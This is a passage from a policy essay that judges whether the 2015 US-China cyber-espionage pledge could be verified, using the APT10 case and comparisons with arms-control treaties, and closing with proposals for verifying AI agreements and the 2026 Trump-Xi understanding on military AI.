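The range of alleged victims suggests that the hackers had several purposes. They took the names, Social Security numbers and salaries of more than 100,000 US Navy personnel, which could help a spy service find people to recruit but would have little commercial use. They also got into computers at a mining company, a biotechnology company and a car parts supplier, where a military purpose is harder to imagine. Seven companies in aviation, space and satellite technology could have interested either an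 air force or an aircraft maker.

Prosecutors did not need to decide among these purposes. They charged the two men with conspiracy to commit computer intrusions, conspiracy to commit wire fraud and aggravated identity theft, none of which requires proof that the hackers meant to help a Chinese company. The indictment names no Chinese company that received the files. It also alleges that the hackers usually deleted the stolen files from the compromised computers, which made it harder to identify what they had taken. Investigators may have lost some of the best evidence of what the hackers wanted.

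In *Deputy Attorney General Rod J. Rosenstein Announces Charges Against Chinese Hackers*, Rosenstein went further than the indictment by saying that the activity violated China's 2015 commitment. "We know why they are doing it," he added. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Hackers Associated With the Ministry of State Security Charged*, he said the hackers had given China's intelligence service access to sensitive business information. That access does not show what the service meant to do with the information.

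A commercial motive is still the most likely explanation for at least some of these intrusions. National security might explain spying on one mining company or one car-parts supplier, but it is a less convincing reason to spy on so many ordinary businesses. PwC UK and BAE Systems also found that the campaign against service providers grew after early 2016, which means much of it came after the pledge. But the indictment covers 2006 to 2018 and does not specify what the hackers took from each client or when, so an outside reader cannot show that any one theft met all four conditions for a breach.

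### Matching victims to China's industrial plans

Rosenstein's public evidence of motive was that many of the victims worked in industries that the Chinese government wanted to build up. The US Trade Representative's office had relied on the same kind of match earlier that year. *Operation Cloud Hopper* (2017) explains the comparison in more detail. In its Five-Year Plan of March 2016, China promised heavy investment in fields such as new energy, new materials, aerospace and biological medicine. Made in China 2025 listed ten manufacturing industries, from farm machinery and railway equipment to robotics, ships and medical devices. PwC and BAE Systems found that APT10's targets broadly matched these plans, which they expected Chinese companies to base their own strategies on.

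A match between a government's industrial goals and the companies its hackers target is evidence that the government had a motive for the theft. If a government announces that it wants to catch up in electric cars, and its hackers then break into foreign carmakers, there is reason to suspect a connection. The suspicion would be stronger if the hackers had not targeted equally attractive companies in other industries.

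But the plans are so broad that military spies would often target the listed industries too, since aerospace, ships, new materials and information technology all have military uses. The strength of the evidence depends on how much more often commercial thieves hit a listed industry than military spies do. Suppose, with invented figures, that 90 percent of commercial thefts and 70 percent of military ones hit a listed industry. A match should then raise an investigator's estimate of the chance of a commercial motive from 50 percent to only about 56 percent.

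The indictment lists 14 victim companies in APT10's campaign against service providers. They include a financial institution, two consulting firms and a mining company, none of which obviously belongs to any of the ten industries in Made in China 2025. The car-parts supplier would fit if it made parts for electric cars, but the indictment gives no such detail. Some of these companies may still have been victims of commercial espionage, but the industrial plan isn't much help in finding out.

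The type of data the hackers took is a more useful guide. *Operation Cloud Hopper* describes two earlier cases from health care. In 2009, Chinese hackers allegedly broke into three makers of medical devices but apparently did not take patient data, which made industrial espionage the most likely motive. In 2014, hackers may have reached the personal data of 4.5 million people at Community Health Systems, a US health care organization. An analyst could loosely match both cases to "medicine and medical devices", but only the first looks like an attempt to learn how to make a product. Production costs and release dates, like those in the Trimble files, are even better evidence of a commercial motive because an army has little use for them.

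### What the pledge left out

The pledge does not cover some large thefts, however strong the evidence against China. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers had taken the personal data of more than 20 million people from the Office of Personnel Management. According to *Operation Cloud Hopper*, the data included applications for government jobs and security clearances. Such files can help a foreign intelligence service identify officials and learn their weaknesses. China could have carried out the same theft after the pledge without breaking it, as long as it did not intend to help companies compete.

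The later intrusions by the hacking group Salt Typhoon were similar, although the victims were companies. In 2024 US officials disclosed that the hackers, whom they linked to the Chinese government, had broken into American telecommunications firms. The hackers stole call records and gained access to the private communications of some people in government and politics. That looks like traditional intelligence work. But hackers with this access might also listen to an executive discussing a bid, which would breach the pledge if they did it to help a Chinese competitor. Investigators who found the hackers in the network could not tell from their presence alone which calls they wanted.

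The United States had a good reason not to ask for a wider ban, because it spies too. In Directive 28, Obama wrote that the country "must preserve and continue to develop" a strong signals intelligence capability. A ban on all state hacking would have required American agencies to cheat or give up a major source of military and diplomatic intelligence. Washington would almost certainly have refused it. The narrower pledge matched a rule that American agencies were already supposed to follow.

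The omission lets a government relabel a commercial theft as security work. An official who wants a foreign telecommunications company's designs can record the purpose as defense modernization, which may be partly true. Mattis expected this argument over technologies with both civilian and military uses, and doubted that Washington would listen to it. The excuse would be much less believable for the theft of a tractor maker's price list. The omission therefore does the most damage in advanced technology, where many valuable business secrets also have military uses.

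The two governments could have made breaches easier to judge by banning all state hacking of certain companies, whatever its purpose. If they had protected drug makers, for instance, proof that a state had hacked one would have been enough to establish a breach. But the United States would have had to give up some spying, because Directive 28 lets its agencies take trade secrets from any foreign company when national security requires it. The narrow pledge was probably the most that Washington would accept, even though it made a breach very hard to prove.

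### Training AI on the outputs of American models

In 2026 American AI developers complained that Chinese firms were training models on the outputs of American models. In this practice, called distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers. The 2015 pledge does not mention distillation, so any view on whether the pledge covers it is an inference from the wording.

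Distillation probably does not count as cyber-enabled theft. A firm that asks an American company's model questions and saves the answers has not broken into a network, and the company's service sent it those answers. If the firm used false accounts or ignored the terms of service, it may have committed fraud or broken a contract. It arguably also stole a trade secret, because enough answers can let it reproduce abilities that the company spent heavily to develop. The pledge would apply much more clearly if hackers copied the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, from the company's servers.

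The Chinese government would also have to be involved. A firm that copies a model for its own benefit does not put China in breach, even if the firm receives ordinary subsidies. After a US complaint, Chinese officials could hardly claim ignorance of the copying, but failing to stop it is not clearly the same as supporting it. The commercial motive would be easier to show, since a firm that copies a rival's model presumably wants to compete with that rival.

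## Comparing the pledge with arms-control treaties

Governments that distrust each other have often signed arms-control agreements, some of which let each side check on the other. New START, a 2010 treaty, capped the long-range nuclear forces of the United States and Russia. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 each ban a whole class of weapon, and nearly every country has joined both. New START and the chemical convention have detailed verification provisions, but the biological convention has none.

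Verification usually combines a state's own monitoring with cooperation from the state being monitored. National technical means are the satellites, sensors and other remote systems that a state uses to collect information itself. On-site inspections are visits by foreign or international inspectors under rules agreed in advance.

| | The pledge | New START | Chemical Weapons Convention | Biological Weapons Convention |
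|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thing limited | Hacking to steal business secrets for companies' advantage | 1,550 deployed warheads; 700 deployed missiles and bombers; 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not | Chemical weapons, including toxic chemicals held for a forbidden purpose | Germs and toxins of types or in quantities with no peaceful justification, and weapons to deliver them |
| Declarations | None | A database of weapons and sites, with notices of changes | Weapons, weapons plants and many civilian chemical plants | None in the treaty; later conferences asked for yearly reports |
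| Inspections | None | Up to 18 a year | Routine visits to declared sites; challenge inspections anywhere | None |
| Protection of national technical means | None | No interference and no concealment that impedes them | None | None |
| Forum for disputes | Ministerial dialogue and hotline | Bilateral Consultative Commission | Executive Council and conference of member states | Consultation, then complaint to the UN Security Council |

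### How New START and the chemical convention check compliance

New START's negotiators chose to limit things that inspectors could count. The treaty (U.S. Department of State, *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*, 2010) counted each deployed bomber as one warhead, however many bombs it could carry. That rule measured nuclear strength poorly, but inspectors did not have to settle what a bomber might carry in a war.

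Each government declared its weapons and where it kept them, and told the other when the data changed. Inspectors could then visit a missile base and compare the number of warheads on a missile with the declared number. A fact sheet by the State Department's Bureau of Verification, Compliance, and Implementation (2010) describes two types of inspection, and the treaty's protocol limited them to ten a year at bases with deployed weapons and eight at other sites. Satellites and other national technical means collected most of the information, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, and the declarations and inspections confirmed it.

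This system stopped working years before the treaty ended. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, paNOW reported. President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in February 2023, and both sides then stopped exchanging data. New START expired on February 5, 2026. Trump turned down Putin's offer to keep observing its main limits, and by December the two countries had not begun negotiating a replacement, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026).

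The Chemical Weapons Convention has an international inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. Its staff routinely inspect chemical plants, including up to twice a year at plants that handle certain chemicals useful for weapons. A member state can also demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member state. The host can shield unrelated secrets but cannot refuse the inspection, although the organization's Executive Council can stop it by a three-quarters vote. No government requested one in the convention's first 25 years, apparently because doing so means publicly accusing another state of cheating.

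### Why these tools transfer badly to hacking

A government can declare its missiles, and inspectors can find them before anyone fires them. Commercial espionage is conduct that someone with a computer and an internet connection can carry out from an ordinary office. The pledge does not ban hacking units, so even if China accurately declared its units and the number of people in them, the list would not show whether any of them had broken the pledge.

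Shortly after the summit, Good Authority's *What you need to know about the cyberspying deal with China* (2015) noted that satellites reveal nothing about hacking and that inspections would probably reveal little. An arms inspector can at least start with a list of forbidden objects or suspicious sites, but the pledge doesn't put any company's network off limits.

New START protected national technical means of verification. The United States and Russia each promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide weapons from them, apart from exceptions such as shelters at missile bases. For the cyber pledge, the closest substitute for a satellite would be the spying inside Chinese networks that Mattis thought Washington would need. An equivalent rule would require China to leave American spies undisturbed in its networks and stop hiding its messages from them, and the United States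 would have to do the same for Chinese spies. Neither government could agree to that without exposing far more than its commercial espionage.

### The trade-off between transparency and security

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this kind of exposure is the main obstacle to arms control in general. In their model, one state may secretly arm while another watches it. If the watcher relies only on its own intelligence, a deal is possible when:

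δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The left side is the reward a cheat can expect to lose, and the right side is its expected gain from cheating. S is the benefit of the deal that the watcher can offer as a reward. G is how much more the cheat would gain from having the new weapon than from being caught and punished, and k is the cost of trying to build it. The attempt succeeds in a given period with probability λ, the watcher detects it with probability τ, and δ discounts future payoffs.

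With invented values of 10 for S, 40 for G, 1 for k and 0.2 for λ, and no discounting, the deal needs a detection rate of at least 62.5 percent. A more tempting weapon would raise that minimum.

In Coe and Vaynman's model, everyone learns at once when an attempt to arm succeeds. By contrast, a company can use a stolen trade secret, such as a design, for years without anyone noticing. The model also leaves out false alarms, although Coe and Vaynman acknowledge that frequent ones would make a deal harder to sustain. A government has less reason to comply if it expects to be punished anyway. False alarms could be common under the pledge, because theft for military purposes, which it permits, can look commercial.

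Inspections can raise the chance of detecting cheating, but they also reveal other secrets. A deal therefore needs enough openness to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting country would rather exploit what it learns than keep the deal. Sometimes no level of openness meets both requirements.

In Iraq in the 1990s, the office that had hidden the country's weapons programs also protected Saddam Hussein, whom the United States was trying to overthrow. Inspectors could not investigate the concealment without learning about his protection, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Iraq obstructed visits even after suspending its programs, and senior American officials took this as a sign that it was hiding weapons.

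A Chinese hacking unit could present the same problem if it spied for both military and commercial purposes. American inspectors who searched its computers for stolen trade secrets would also find its tools, sources and the targets of its permitted spying. Chinese inspectors at the US National Security Agency would learn just as much. If Beijing refused such an inspection, this would be poor evidence of commercial theft, because an innocent government would refuse too.

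Negotiators have sometimes eased the trade-off. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty eliminated American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realized it could not accept such inspections itself. According to Coe and Vaynman, the Americans later proposed inspecting one production facility, using a sensor that would show whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing details of permitted ones.

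Verification worked for missile treaties because banned and permitted missiles differed physically. The pledge instead distinguished thefts by their purpose. A sensor on a Chinese network might detect a stolen receiver design as it arrived, but not why it was stolen.

Coe and Vaynman also consider a neutral monitor that would see everything but report only whether a state was complying. This might suit the pledge better than American inspectors would. But the monitor would need access to the most secret parts of both governments, and each would worry that the other had recruited someone on the monitor's staff. Coe and Vaynman also note that cyber weapons are harder to limit than large warships, which are easy to tell from civilian ships.

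### The Biological Weapons Convention as the closest match

The Biological Weapons Convention resembles the pledge more than the other treaties do, because it also bans activities based on their purpose and has no verification system. Its members may keep dangerous germs to develop vaccines or defenses, but not to make weapons. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) describe the general problem in *Dual Use Deception*: almost all technology has both civilian and military uses, and states want to restrain the military uses without losing the civilian ones.

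A treaty can be verified even if it defines violations partly by purpose. The Chemical Weapons Convention defines a weapon partly by what its owner intends to do with a chemical, yet inspectors can measure stocks and examine plants. That convention and the Biological Weapons Convention both consider types and quantities as well. A government with tons of anthrax cannot plausibly claim to need it all for vaccine research. The pledge has no such threshold, because even a huge theft of aircraft designs could be meant for an air force rather than a company.

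The Biological Weapons Convention has no verification system, but the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built one of the largest biological weapons programs in history, as the R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* recounts. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed dozens of people. American officials suspected a weapons accident, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the military's responsibility only in 1992.

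The R Street Institute warns that such agreements restrain honest governments and give cheats an advantage. This objection is serious for many arms limits but weaker for the pledge, because Directive 28 already barred American agencies from commercial espionage. The United States therefore gave up no spying by making the pledge, although it might have imposed sanctions sooner without it.

From 1995, diplomats negotiated a protocol for verifying compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention. It would have required countries to declare certain laboratories and allowed visits and investigations. In July 2001 the US negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the draft and said further changes could not rescue it. The US government argued that the protocol would not improve its ability to verify compliance and would put national security and confidential business information at risk. The negotiations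 collapsed without American support.

The two objections are the two sides of the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe. A small weapons laboratory would be easy to hide from inspectors, while an honest drug company or defense laboratory could lose valuable secrets to them. Washington also worried that verification would expose the kind of business information that the pledge later tried to protect. The same worry would arise if Chinese inspectors had to examine an American company's files to confirm that none of them came from a Chinese rival.

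### Treaties do not settle compliance either

Inspectors do not settle every accusation under real arms-control treaties, so it would be unfair to hold the pledge to that standard. The United States and Russia spent five years arguing over one missile under the INF Treaty, and missiles are much easier to define than commercial espionage.

In 2014 the US government accused Russia of testing a ground-launched cruise missile beyond the treaty's 500-kilometer threshold, and it later identified the missile as the 9M729. Russia first denied that the missile existed, then said that its maximum range was 480 kilometers. In January 2019 Russian officers displayed the missile's launch canister to foreign military attachés. American officials stayed away, saying that a display could not show how far the missile flew.

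In November 2018, Dan Coats, the US director of national intelligence, said Russia had tested the missile over long distances from a fixed launcher and over shorter distances from a mobile one. The treaty allowed long-distance tests from a fixed launcher if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft, so even in arms control, the legality of a test could depend on the missile's intended use.

The INF Treaty's regular inspections had ended in 2001, and meetings of its dispute commission did not resolve the US claim that Russia had breached the treaty. The United States withdrew in August 2019, and Russia had still not admitted a breach. But the two governments were arguing about a particular missile and a published limit, and America's NATO allies endorsed the US finding. For the cyber pledge, by contrast, Good Authority had expected Washington to find it hard to release enough detail to persuade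 other countries that China was breaking it.

New START also left some doubt about compliance, even though it limited things that inspectors could count. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* cites a US assessment that Russia may have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number during parts of 2024. By then inspectors had been absent for years, and the United States was relying on national technical means. But US reports after the suspension found no large-scale activity above the treaty's limits. American officials could tell a small possible excess from a large one, which the public evidence on the pledge does not allow.

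The strategist Fred Iklé thought that responding to a violation was harder than detecting one. In his 1961 *Foreign Affairs* article *After Detection—What?*, he argued that a potential violator considers both the chance of detection and the other side's likely response. A democracy might hesitate to respond because its evidence is ambiguous, its public wants to keep the agreement, or a strong response would be expensive. Good monitoring will not deter a violator that expects this hesitation.

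James Lewis, who had called Iklé's article the best discussion of cheating, took a similar view of the pledge. In CSIS's *Moving Forward with the Obama-Xi Cybersecurity Agreement* (2015), he wrote that strategic understandings usually lack the defined procedures and penalties of trade agreements. He expected China to backslide and watch how the United States reacted, with this "process of action and response" setting the limits of compliance.

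Lewis was right that the lack of a penalty clause did not make the pledge worthless. Washington could still impose sanctions or bring charges, and he thought the threat of sanctions had helped to produce the pledge. But such penalties would help enforce it only if Washington imposed them for thefts that the pledge covered. If the United States mistook a military theft for a commercial one and punished the Chinese hackers responsible, Beijing might conclude that the distinction did not matter. And if the United States punished only the thefts it could prove in public, Beijing might learn to hide the rest. Lewis himself wrote that verification was essential.

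### Verification and the Trump–Xi understandings on AI

Recent proposals for verifying agreements on AI again rely on tracking physical objects. Training the most capable models takes thousands of specialized chips, which governments can count more easily than they can judge what a model can do. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes limits on the computation used in training. Governments would check these limits by tracking chips, roughly as the parties to New START tracked missiles and launchers, and by verifying how the chips' owners used them.

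Mauricio Baker and colleagues, in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), suggest combining security features inside chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and methods that rely on people, such as whistleblower protection. These are meant to confirm that a developer is following the rules without revealing its confidential work, much as the INF sensor was meant to do for missiles. They acknowledge that engineers have yet to build or thoroughly test many of the devices.

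The R Street Institute doubts the comparison with arms control. It argues that AI has no equivalent of a warship's tonnage, and that a lawful research program would look the same as one breaking a treaty. Counting chips partly addresses this problem by measuring a project's scale, but it does not show what the developers are trying to make.

MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) would avoid the problem by seeking a less demanding agreement. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, they call for experts from the two governments to exchange safety methods without negotiating limits. They cite the 2024 statement in which Biden and Xi affirmed human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. In their view, each government wanted that restraint for its own reasons, whether or not the other accepted it. Verification matters less when neither side is tempted to cheat, though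 a government could still change its policy in secret.

The Trump administration's talks with China have so far produced little that anyone could verify. Before Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, the administration announced an AI dialogue and a hotline, but the summit yielded no further details, according to *Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety* (Prescott, 2026). The two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. Afterward, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

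*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted that neither government explained how the agreement would work. Without published terms, it is unclear what "involved" requires. An officer who examined each target before a strike would presumably count, but so might one who approved a list of a hundred targets in a few seconds. Satellite images could not show the difference, and an inspector would need to see the orders and software that each country's armed forces use in combat.
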